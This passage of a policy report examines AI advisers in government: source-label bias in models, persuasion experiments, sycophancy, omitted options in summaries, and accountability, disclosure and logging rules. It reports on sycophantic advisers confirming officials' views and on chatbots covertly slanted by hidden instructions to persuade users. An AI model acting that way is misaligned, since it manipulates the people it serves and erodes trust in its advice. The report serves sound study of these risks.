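| National security | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Civil rights | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The source's effect on GPT-6 Sol's ratings depended on the argument, probably because a national security argument seemed out of character for CODEPINK. Naming the College Republicans instead raised one rating by 0.28 and lowered the other by 0.02, whereas greater trust in them alone would have raised both by about the same amount. The study had no version without a source, so it can't establish whether CODEPINK's name lowered the model's ratings or the College Republicans' name raised them. GPT-4o showed little of this pattern on any pair of sources.

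Germani and Spitale (2025) found a more extreme case in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*. As Loi recounts, a model's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85 per cent to zero when the statement was attributed to "a person from China". The model's explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to side with the Chinese government, so its answer depended on who was likely to make the statement rather than on whether the statement was right.

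Source labels also bias human analysts. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that they distort people's judgements of fallacies more than models' judgements. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) found that models could not reliably tell strong arguments from weak ones. So a committee should pay little attention to whether a model scores an argument at 0.65 or 0.72, even when the sources' names are removed.

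A source's name is sometimes relevant, though. If a landlords' association admits that most of its members could afford the council's rent cap, that is more informative than the same statement from a tenants' union, because the admission could harm the association's interests. Loi argues that a model should take such potential harm into account when it cannot check a claim directly, and that it should judge three things separately: how good the reasoning is, how credible the source is, and whether the source really said it. Doubt about whether the Swiss Energy Foundation wrote a text, for example, should not lower the score for the text's reasoning.

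### Do officials accept whatever the machine recommends?

Officials might follow AI advice too readily in general (automation bias) or mainly when it fits what they already believe (selective adherence). The difference is easy to miss in an average. Suppose two groups of officials each receive 200 wrong recommendations, half of which match the officials' initial opinions.

| Group | Followed when the advice matched their opinion | Followed when it contradicted their opinion | Followed overall |
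|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Selective adherence | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 60% |

A general warning not to trust machines might help the first group. But the second group already distrusts the machine whenever it disagrees with them, so the warning could give them another excuse to ignore unwelcome advice.

Two experiments in the Netherlands tested for these patterns using predictions of teachers' performance. Each prediction contradicted other evidence about the teacher and came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though participants could still have trusted both too much. In the second experiment, participants more readily accepted a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped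 ethnic minority, whichever source it came from.

The researchers later repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants and did not find this selective pattern. A scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the childcare benefits system had recently made officials more alert to the danger, which may explain the difference. If so, the result suggests that awareness helps, but it may fade.

*'Just like I thought'* (2023) tested Dutch police officers with a realistic mock-up of a system that predicts crime. The officers were selective, trusting and following its recommendations when these agreed with their professional intuition. Explaining a recommendation had no effect on their trust. The paper concludes that officers who use their own judgement may catch the system's mistakes, but may also reject its advice when it is right and they are biased.

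All of these experiments used fixed predictions about people or places, but a language model can adapt its answer to the official. Suppose the chair of the housing committee writes, "I'm worried that landlords will sell up if we pass the cap." A sycophantic adviser replies that the evidence supports this worry, and the chair trusts the reply because it matches what they already thought. The chair's opinion hasn't changed, so a study of persuasion would record no effect. But the chair may now be more certain and less willing to hear from tenants. Researchers would need to measure officials' confidence and how much further evidence they look for, as well as which side they take.

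### AI against expert persuaders

Whoever supplies an AI adviser or controls its instructions could also try to use it to change opinions on purpose. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well current models can do this, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on political opinion, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something non-political.

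| Human persuaders | Shift they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, they did not improve significantly, and AI still led by 4.1 points.

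AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very poor at noticing which persuaders had made things up.

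Even when nobody intends to persuade, a committee may find a memo with 40 claims more convincing than one with 12, although the extra 28 may be wrong and nobody has time to check them.

AI's effect on people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 between five and ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate test, AI raised donations to a charity by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

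### Eight weeks of covert argument

Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to have a conversation about politics, which few people would choose to have with a persuasive chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, examined what happens in more ordinary use. They built their own chatbot, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and had them use it for four weeks to get used to it. Then they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the next eight weeks:

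- One group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It could do so only when the conversation offered a natural opening, and at most once per conversation.
- Another used the same chatbot without those instructions.
- The third also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

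The researchers asked people whether they supported a basic income of $1,500 a month. In a ballot on that proposal, the covert arguments would have moved the vote by about 1 percentage point, and the true effect could easily have been zero (95 per cent confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The open conversation would have moved it by 21 points. On a fuller scale of three questions, the covert arguments' effect was 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely opinions vary between people, and the open conversation's was 0.36.

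The effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people in the covert group. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, and the share reached 60 per cent by the end. But this explains only part of the difference, because a passing remark is also much weaker than a sustained argument. Even if the whole effect came from that 60 per cent, it would be about 0.06 standard deviations for each of them, still far below the effect of an open conversation.

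A test that Velez and colleagues ran before the main experiment is more relevant to policy advice. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and the effect was still 0.10 three weeks later. The slant was hidden, but the conversation was about the subject on which opinions were measured.

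An official who uses an AI adviser to work on the rent cap raises the subject every time, so the adviser doesn't risk looking strange by bringing up rents in an unrelated conversation. The finding that covert persuasion barely works in everyday use therefore gives a council little reassurance about a slanted adviser that it consults for weeks on one bill.

### Would officials react like members of the public?

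If the council's 15 members reacted like the American voters, a shift of 1 percentage point would equal about a seventh of a vote, and a shift of 21 points would equal about three votes, on a rent cap that has a majority of one. But neither study tested legislators, and there are good reasons to expect AI advice to sway them less.

Legislators usually know more about the subject than the participants in the experiments did, and they have a party position to defend. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage over human persuaders was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points versus 7.0). A legislator who changes sides also has to explain the change to colleagues, voters and the press. Staff can check the adviser's claims, and opponents have a strong incentive to look for mistakes. Participants in the experiments had nobody to consult and faced no consequences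 for changing their minds.

Some of these protections are weaker than they look. Many clauses and amendments are too technical or obscure for a party to have a position on them. Staff are an independent check only if they didn't get their view from the same adviser, and the person a chatbot persuades may well be the assistant who writes the memo. A minister who uses a chatbot as much as Germany's digital minister says he does has far more exposure than anyone in these experiments. The effect may also not fade in time, because a member may vote the day after reading a memo.

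An AI adviser would probably rarely change an official's position on a prominent party issue. It could have much more influence on details that few people have thought about, and on officials who haven't yet made up their minds. Researchers could test this by giving legislative staff slanted and balanced memos on both prominent issues and little-known details, then correcting the slant before anyone used the memos.

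### Do offices that share a model end up thinking alike?

A government also has to worry about AI advice swaying many offices at once. Three ministries that rely on one model's answer about a rent cap may all overlook the same effect, just as errors that council members share do not cancel out in a vote.

Sycophancy may not protect against this, even though it gives different offices different answers, because it may change only the conclusion. In AlgorithmWatch's email test, the two politicians' offices received opposite conclusions about the same two options, strong regulation or not. The prompt had set those options, but in ordinary use a model could supply them itself. Two ministries could then argue over the options the model had given them both, without either suggesting a third.

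Nobody seems to have measured whether government officials who use the same AI model start to sound alike. AI agents wrote similar opinions on the Habermolt website, which is some evidence that one model can have this effect on different people, but officials edit what a model gives them and add what they know. AlgorithmWatch points out that reviewing a model's answers one at a time can't reveal convergence, because each may look reasonable on its own, so someone has to compare them.

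As it introduces an AI adviser, a government could test whether the adviser makes different offices' memos more alike. It would give some offices, chosen at random, access six months before the others, and have readers list the options, risks and arguments in each office's memos on the same bills. The overlap between two memos is the number of points they share divided by the number of different points they contain in total. Two memos with ten points each, six of them shared, contain 14 different points, so their overlap is 6 ÷ 14, or 43 per cent. If average overlap rose from 30 to 50 per cent among offices with the adviser but stayed at 30 per cent among the others, the adviser would be the likely cause.

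More overlap could be an improvement, since the ministries might all have found an important study that most of them used to miss. The readers would also need to check which points had disappeared and ask outside experts whether those points were valuable. Shared mistakes would be especially strong evidence of a common source. Three analysts may independently notice that a cap could discourage repairs, but they are very unlikely to invent the same wrong date for the same law.

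### Which precautions are likely to help?

AlgorithmWatch supports asking the same question with several different prompts, as German government guidelines also suggest. This is a good way to check whether an answer is stable. The committee's staff could ask the model which side the evidence on the rent cap favours, presenting themselves ten times as assistants to a pro-tenant party and ten times as assistants to a pro-landlord one, with a new conversation each time. If the evidence favoured the cap according to nine of the first ten answers but only two of the second ten, a difference that large would occur by chance only about once in 200 tests. The committee should then disregard the model's verdict and use the model only to find the evidence.

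Varying the prompt doesn't reveal a mistake the model makes every time. It also gives an official several answers to choose from, and the most convenient one will be tempting. Staff should therefore choose their prompts beforehand and show the committee all the answers.

Hiding the names of sources should reduce some of the bias that Loi found. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested models on conflicting facts and found that drawing less attention to the sources in the prompt weakened the models' preference for some sources over others, but did not remove it. Staff could ask a model to assess an argument without naming its source, then ask separately what the source's record and interests add. That would keep the useful information about the landlords' association without letting it affect the score for the reasoning.

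Another common suggestion is that officials should form their own view before they see the advice. This gives them something to compare it with, and colleagues can see afterwards how the advice changed their view. But it doesn't reliably protect officials from wrong advice. In the university admissions experiment, people who predicted first and then saw a simple recommendation still followed most of the wrong ones. The experiment had no group that saw the recommendation first, so it can't show whether predicting first helped.

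Forming a view first could even make selective adherence worse. The police officers already had intuitions, and followed the system when its advice matched them. An official who has just written "the cap will reduce construction" may welcome a memo that supports this view and search for faults in one that contradicts it. It would probably help to also write down what evidence would change the view, such as figures from three cities where construction held up under a similar cap, so that the official has a standard to apply to advice on either side. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI advice.

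Shorter answers might also help, since AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when it had to write as briefly as they did, but AlgorithmWatch mentions research suggesting that models can become less accurate when users ask them to be more concise. It may be safer to let the model write at length, then have a staff member choose the ten or so claims that the decision depends on and check each one. The committee would read only those claims, with the full text available to anyone who wants to see what the staff member left out.

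## Who answers for AI-assisted advice?

Official rules generally make the public body using an AI adviser responsible for the result, and the body cannot pass that responsibility to the machine. In practice, it can still be hard to hold anyone responsible, because the person who signs a memo may not know what the adviser left out. Most rules require someone to check AI output, but few specify what to look for.

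### How an option can disappear

Suppose a housing ministry is drafting a national bill to cap rents. A consultant's 180-page report describes four versions, and the fourth exempts people who let out a single flat. An official asks an AI adviser for a one-page summary of the main options, and the summary covers only the first three. The official checks every sentence of it against the report and finds no mistakes. The minister picks one of the three, and parliament debates a bill that has no such exemption.

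A year later, many small landlords have sold their flats, and a parliamentary committee asks why nobody considered exempting them. The supplier sold a general tool and never promised complete summaries. The ministry's digital team had limited the tool's answers to one page. The official can show that every sentence was true, and the minister can show that the memo offered a choice.

Checking each sentence of an AI-generated summary can reveal errors such as invented references, but finding omissions requires reading the original report. If an exemption appeared on only one page of a 180-page report, an official who read 18 pages at random would have a 10 per cent chance of finding it.

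The wording of a prompt can also lead an AI tool to omit something. Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025), written by the British government team behind an AI tool called Assist, describes a fictional researcher who prompts for findings that demonstrate a policy's benefits. The researcher gets a one-sided summary, likes it and passes it on. Months later, the decision-makers have to revise their choices because of factors the summary had played down.

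### Responsibility on paper

Britain's main guidance, the Government Digital Service's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (2025), states that responsibility for any decision that AI supports "always rests with the public organisation". Each project should have a senior owner accountable for its use of AI, and contracts should define what the supplier is liable for. A contract could oblige the supplier to warn the ministry before changing the model, but it could not make the supplier answer to parliament for the rent cap.

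The playbook divides accountability into three parts. Answerability means knowing who is responsible at each stage, auditability means keeping documents that let others check what happened, and liability means everyone involved understands their legal duties. The housing ministry could have answerability and liability and still be unable to explain the missing exemption, because nobody kept a record of how four options became three.

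German rules put more weight on the individual. The *Leitlinien für den Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Bundesverwaltung*, the digital ministry's (BMDS) guidelines for federal staff, treat AI-assisted work as the employee's own, with the usual responsibility for its quality and legality. This makes it clear whom to ask about a memo. But managers who give an official ten minutes to check a 180-page report should answer for that decision.

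### Four sets of rules

The IPU (2024) guidelines are advice that each parliament can adapt. The German guidelines are also mostly recommendations, and the British playbook mixes advice with a few firm requirements. The UAE's rules are law, which the cabinet issued as a decree-law in late 2026 (Al Amir, *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*).

| Rules | Permitted tasks | Required checking | Disclosure | Records |
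|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPU | Research, comparing laws, mapping amendments, summaries | Experts validate outputs | Label AI-assisted documents with the tool and version | Store data for audits |
| UK Government | Most tasks, but no fully automated significant decisions | People validate high-risk decisions | Central departments publish details of tools used in decision-making | Document every stage of a system's life |
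| BMDS | Whatever the head of each authority approves | Users check content, in depth or lightly depending on its purpose | Label unchecked text; checked and edited text normally needs no label | Follow any documentation rules of the authority |
| Al Amir on the UAE | Analysis and recommendations, but no discretionary powers | Oversight in proportion to risk and autonomy | Tell people affected by a legal decision if AI played a substantive role | No specific duty reported |

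The lists of permitted tasks are less clear than they look. The IPU suggests using AI to assess a bill's impact, but its *Risks and challenges for parliaments* advises extreme caution about putting AI into core legislative systems. The effect of the UAE's ban on AI using discretionary powers depends on what officials do with AI recommendations. An official who accepts every recommendation has in practice handed the discretion to the AI, even though the official's name is still on the decision.

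None of these rules would reliably have saved the exemption. The British register would show that the ministry used a summarising tool, but not that the tool had shortened this report. The German guidelines let users decide how thoroughly to check a summary against the original, and this official had checked every sentence of the summary. The UAE's duty to inform people covers decisions or procedures with legal consequences for them, so a landlord would probably not be told about an option that never reached the minister.

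The IPU's approach would probably work best. A label might prompt a sceptical reader to open the report, and the stored data would let an auditor reconstruct what happened. But an audit would probably happen only after someone complained.

### Should members of parliament follow the same rules?

In November 2026 the European Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, warned members not to let AI replace the legislative process and said they must remain personally responsible for every legislative decision. Kitson (2026), in *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*, reports that she accepts AI help with drafting amendments but does not think AI can replace debate or the critical thinking that complex legal decisions need.

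Since 2024 the Parliament's own rules have required staff to disclose when they use AI for their work, but members need not do so for speeches or amendments. The administration is preparing guidelines based on being open about AI use, keeping confidential documents off public platforms and checking thoroughly. The Parliament may have to change its Rules of Procedure to bind members.

For an elected member, personal responsibility mostly means answering to voters, who cannot judge a use of AI that they don't know about. This is why Metsola wants the Parliament to be open about it. But a duty to disclose only AI use would be inconsistent, because a member would have to label an amendment that Claude drafted but not one that a landlords' association supplied. It would also be hard to enforce, since detectors are too unreliable to prove that a particular member broke the rule. Committees could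 instead expect members to explain what their amendments would change and which evidence supports them, whoever wrote the text. A member would then find it hard to defend an amendment that referred to a non-existent law.

### Disclosure that grows with the model's role

Fourie and colleagues offer a way to decide how much to disclose. Their CRAFT principles are control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Control means choosing deliberately what to use a model for and staying able to do the work without it. Rigour means treating its output as unverified until someone has checked it against original sources. Accountability requires a named person to answer for each decision, and fairness requires looking for groups and views the model has under-represented.

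Officials should disclose more about their use of AI as its role moves from wording to substance. An official who used AI to correct the grammar of a rent-cap memo might need only a brief general statement. One who used it to summarise the consultant's report should name the report and the tool, and one who adopted an option the model suggested should identify the option. Fourie and colleagues want disclosure because people need to understand how a policy came about to accept it as legitimate. They do not regard undisclosed use as plagiarism, because a model is not an author whose work someone could steal.

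Their own paper shows how this can work. It discloses that a language model helped to collect and combine sources, criticised key parts of the text, wrote the first draft of the summary table and helped with the final edit. The authors claim the argument as their own and take responsibility for the content. This disclosure is more useful than an "AI-assisted" label because readers can tell which parts the model contributed to.

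However, the line between wording and substance is blurred. An AI asked to "cut this memo to one page" could easily remove an option, even though the request seems to be only about wording. Officials should therefore treat summarising as substantive work.

The German rule depends instead on whether an official has checked the text. If a model suggests an exemption for small landlords and an official checks and rewrites the text, the memo normally needs no label. Under CRAFT, it would need a fairly full one. One advantage of the German approach is that if most memos involve AI, labelling all of them would tell readers little. The German government also argues that its rule matches the EU's AI Act. The drawback is that checking whether an idea is sound does not reveal where it came from.

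This became a political issue in June 2026. Die Zeit reported that at least one speech by the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, was entirely AI-generated, and that four of his speeches to the Bundestag probably contained whole passages written by AI. The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, whose rules exclude AI-generated text from original articles, removed a guest article by him from its website. The ministry had not told editors about its use of AI. The guidelines would normally have required no label if someone had checked and edited the texts, but they also recommend openness, especially with the public.

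### What must the reviewer do?

AlgorithmWatch reviewed guidance from Britain, Germany, Switzerland and EU institutions and found that it too often endorses human oversight without specifying how to carry it out. An official who skimmed a memo and approved it would technically be a human "in the loop". The guidance tells officials to review AI output, but not how to find bias that fact-checking misses. The British playbook, for instance, assumes that the reviewer can identify what the AI contributed.

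The German guidelines are more specific than this criticism suggests. Officials who use a model for research need enough expertise to question its answers, and should consult a knowledgeable colleague if they are unsure. But the checks in the guidelines concern facts, sources, personal data and discriminatory or distorted content. A missing option might count as a distortion, but the guidelines include no instruction to look for missing options.

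In August 2026 the opposition party AfD asked the German government how it prevents oversight from becoming a mere signature. The government replied in *Kriterien und Grenzen für den Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz bei Verwaltungsentscheidungen des Bundes* (Bundesregierung, 2026) that it follows Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires a different assessment for each system. That article covers high-risk systems, and a chatbot that summarises housing reports may well not qualify. Even where the article applies, the reply gives officials no procedure to follow.

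Reviewers also need time, relevant expertise, and either the authority or the confidence to challenge the output, according to the Government Communications toolkit. Suppose a reviewer with a 37-hour week receives 30 AI-assisted memos, and a proper check takes three hours. Even with no other work, the reviewer can properly check only 12. If a rule requires a signature on all 30, the reviewer will have to sign the other 18 without a proper check.

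A person reviewing an AI's advice needs a good reason to think it is wrong, as well as the authority to override it. The toolkit cites research in which judges reviewed an algorithm's bail recommendations and most of their overrides added bias. A bail decision differs from a policy memo, but the reviewer needs a good reason in both cases.

AlgorithmWatch is working on guidance of its own. It suggests that officials treat every AI output as a first draft reflecting choices they did not make, and show how they challenged or accepted those choices. For the rent-cap summary, a useful review could take three steps:

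1. Before reading the summary, list the options in the original report, using its table of contents or asking its author.
2. Compare the two lists, then check the claims that the decision depends on.
3. Record what changed, what stayed out and why.

The first step might take five minutes, and it would probably have caught the missing exemption. A ministry could also test its reviewers by mixing memos with known faults into their usual work. If they caught 16 of 20 wrong figures but only 3 of 20 missing options, the ministry would know that its oversight was good at catching factual errors but not omissions.

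A reviewer can reject a memo but cannot fix an AI tool that keeps leaving things out. IPU's *Ethical principles* therefore recommends that each parliament give a specific post or body the power to withdraw an AI system that fails to meet its standards. Reviewers would need to report omissions to whoever holds that power, who would otherwise see only isolated mistakes.

### Should governments publish prompts and logs?

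A log of the rent-cap conversation would settle much of the committee's inquiry. It would show whether the official had asked for "the main options" or "three options", and whether the tool had received the whole report. Logs would also let a government check whether several offices had relied on the same answer.

A parliamentary committee can summon a human adviser and ask what the adviser told the minister. It can't usefully question a model in this way, because the same prompt may produce a different answer, and the supplier may have replaced the model since. This is one reason to keep logs of AI advice, which may be the only reliable evidence of what the advice was.

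The case against publishing logs is also strong. Prompts may contain personal data, unpublished budgets or a negotiating position. Officials also need room to explore bad ideas. Someone preparing the rent cap might sensibly ask for the best arguments against the minister's policy, or ask what would happen if the government abolished all tenant protection. Either question could look like a secret plan if it appeared in a newspaper. If officials expected publication, they might stop asking such questions or ask them from a private account, leaving the ministry with no record.

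The German government has taken a restrictive view. After the reports about Wildberger's speeches, the opposition party Die Linke asked which models and prompts had produced them and what the ministry had put on file. The federal government replied that prompts and the extent of AI use are normally intermediate results of internal work, and that it had no further information (Bundesregierung, 2026). That description is reasonable for a brainstorming session but less convincing for a prompt whose answer goes almost unchanged into a speech to parliament.

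A month later the government told the AfD that it requires officials to document AI-supported administrative procedures in the files. The two answers may be compatible, since a speech is not an administrative procedure in the way a decision on a benefit claim is. A memo recommending a rent cap falls between a speech and a benefit decision, and it is unclear from either answer whether the prompts used to write it belong in the file.

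Logs of AI use can be kept for auditors without being published. The transparency section of IPU's *Ethical principles* recommends continuous data storage for auditing. A ministry could keep the prompt, source documents, answer and model version whenever AI output goes into formal advice, and auditors or a parliamentary committee could inspect them after the decision. Private brainstorming would not be recorded, so the logs may miss the most influential idea. This compromise still seems better than publishing everything or keeping nothing. AlgorithmWatch asks whether documentation changes behaviour or only creates paperwork, and nobody seems to have measured this for policy advice.

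### Dependence on suppliers

A government may be responsible for advice from a system it doesn't control. Fourie and colleagues warn that software companies often switch AI tools on by default, under terms that can change without notice. If a supplier updates its model between the first draft of a memo and the last, the two drafts may differ because of a change no official chose or even noticed.

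The evidence so far consists mostly of purchasing decisions, such as Britain's replacement of Redbox with Microsoft's Copilot Chat. According to AlgorithmWatch, the Cabinet Office is moving to Google's Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice agreed a deal with OpenAI to give ChatGPT Enterprise to 2,500 civil servants. Redbox relied on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it was never fully independent. These changes show that departments can switch tools fairly quickly, but mostly among a few large American companies.

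The German guidelines recommend that authorities consider how easily they could change supplier later and how much influence they would have over the supplier. They also recommend preferring, where possible, models with a transparent training process and freely available parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The government also runs a central platform, KIPITZ, in its own data centres, where staff can process documents at Germany's lowest level of secrecy without sending data to an outside AI company. This protects the data and gives the government more control over when a model changes, but the model still reflects the choices its developer made in training.

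British guidance deals with the problem mainly through contracts and contingency plans. Departments should have a fallback for critical work in case they have to shut a system down. For policy advice, a fallback is only useful if staff can still write the memo themselves. Contracts may need to cover a transfer to another supplier and help with defending a legal challenge. The Government Digital Service's *Guidance for AI adoption* describes a government plan to update its advice on buying AI in April 2026.

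### Do officials lose their skills?

Fourie and colleagues list deskilling, the gradual loss of analytical and drafting ability, among the risks of relying on language models, but they do not measure it. There seems to be no good study of deskilling among policy staff. The evidence from legislatures is mostly anecdotal. For example, a South Dakota senator felt that research standards had fallen within a year, but that could reflect lower standards of evidence in one chamber as easily as a loss of ability.

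The worry is plausible because drafting also trains analysts. An analyst who has read twenty housing reports knows that they often discuss exemptions near the end and will notice when a summary contains none, but a recruit who has only read AI summaries may not. In ten years, that recruit may be the senior official who reviews such summaries. The German guidelines require authorities to preserve the expertise a task needs and to keep building it, but they do not prescribe a way to measure it.

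Cutting staff would make this worse. The Government Communications toolkit gives the example of a manager who reduces a team because its members now have AI assistants. The remaining staff must run the AI tools and do all the work that still needs human knowledge, which leaves less time for checking. The example is invented, so it doesn't show how often such cuts happen.

AI might also improve some skills, for example if analysts use it to criticise their drafts. A ministry could measure the effect by giving an AI tool to a randomly chosen half of its analysts a year before the rest. It could then have everyone write a short memo without AI and count each group's errors and missing options. If the group that got the tool first did worse, the ministry could reserve some reports for staff to read and summarise without AI, starting with new recruits.
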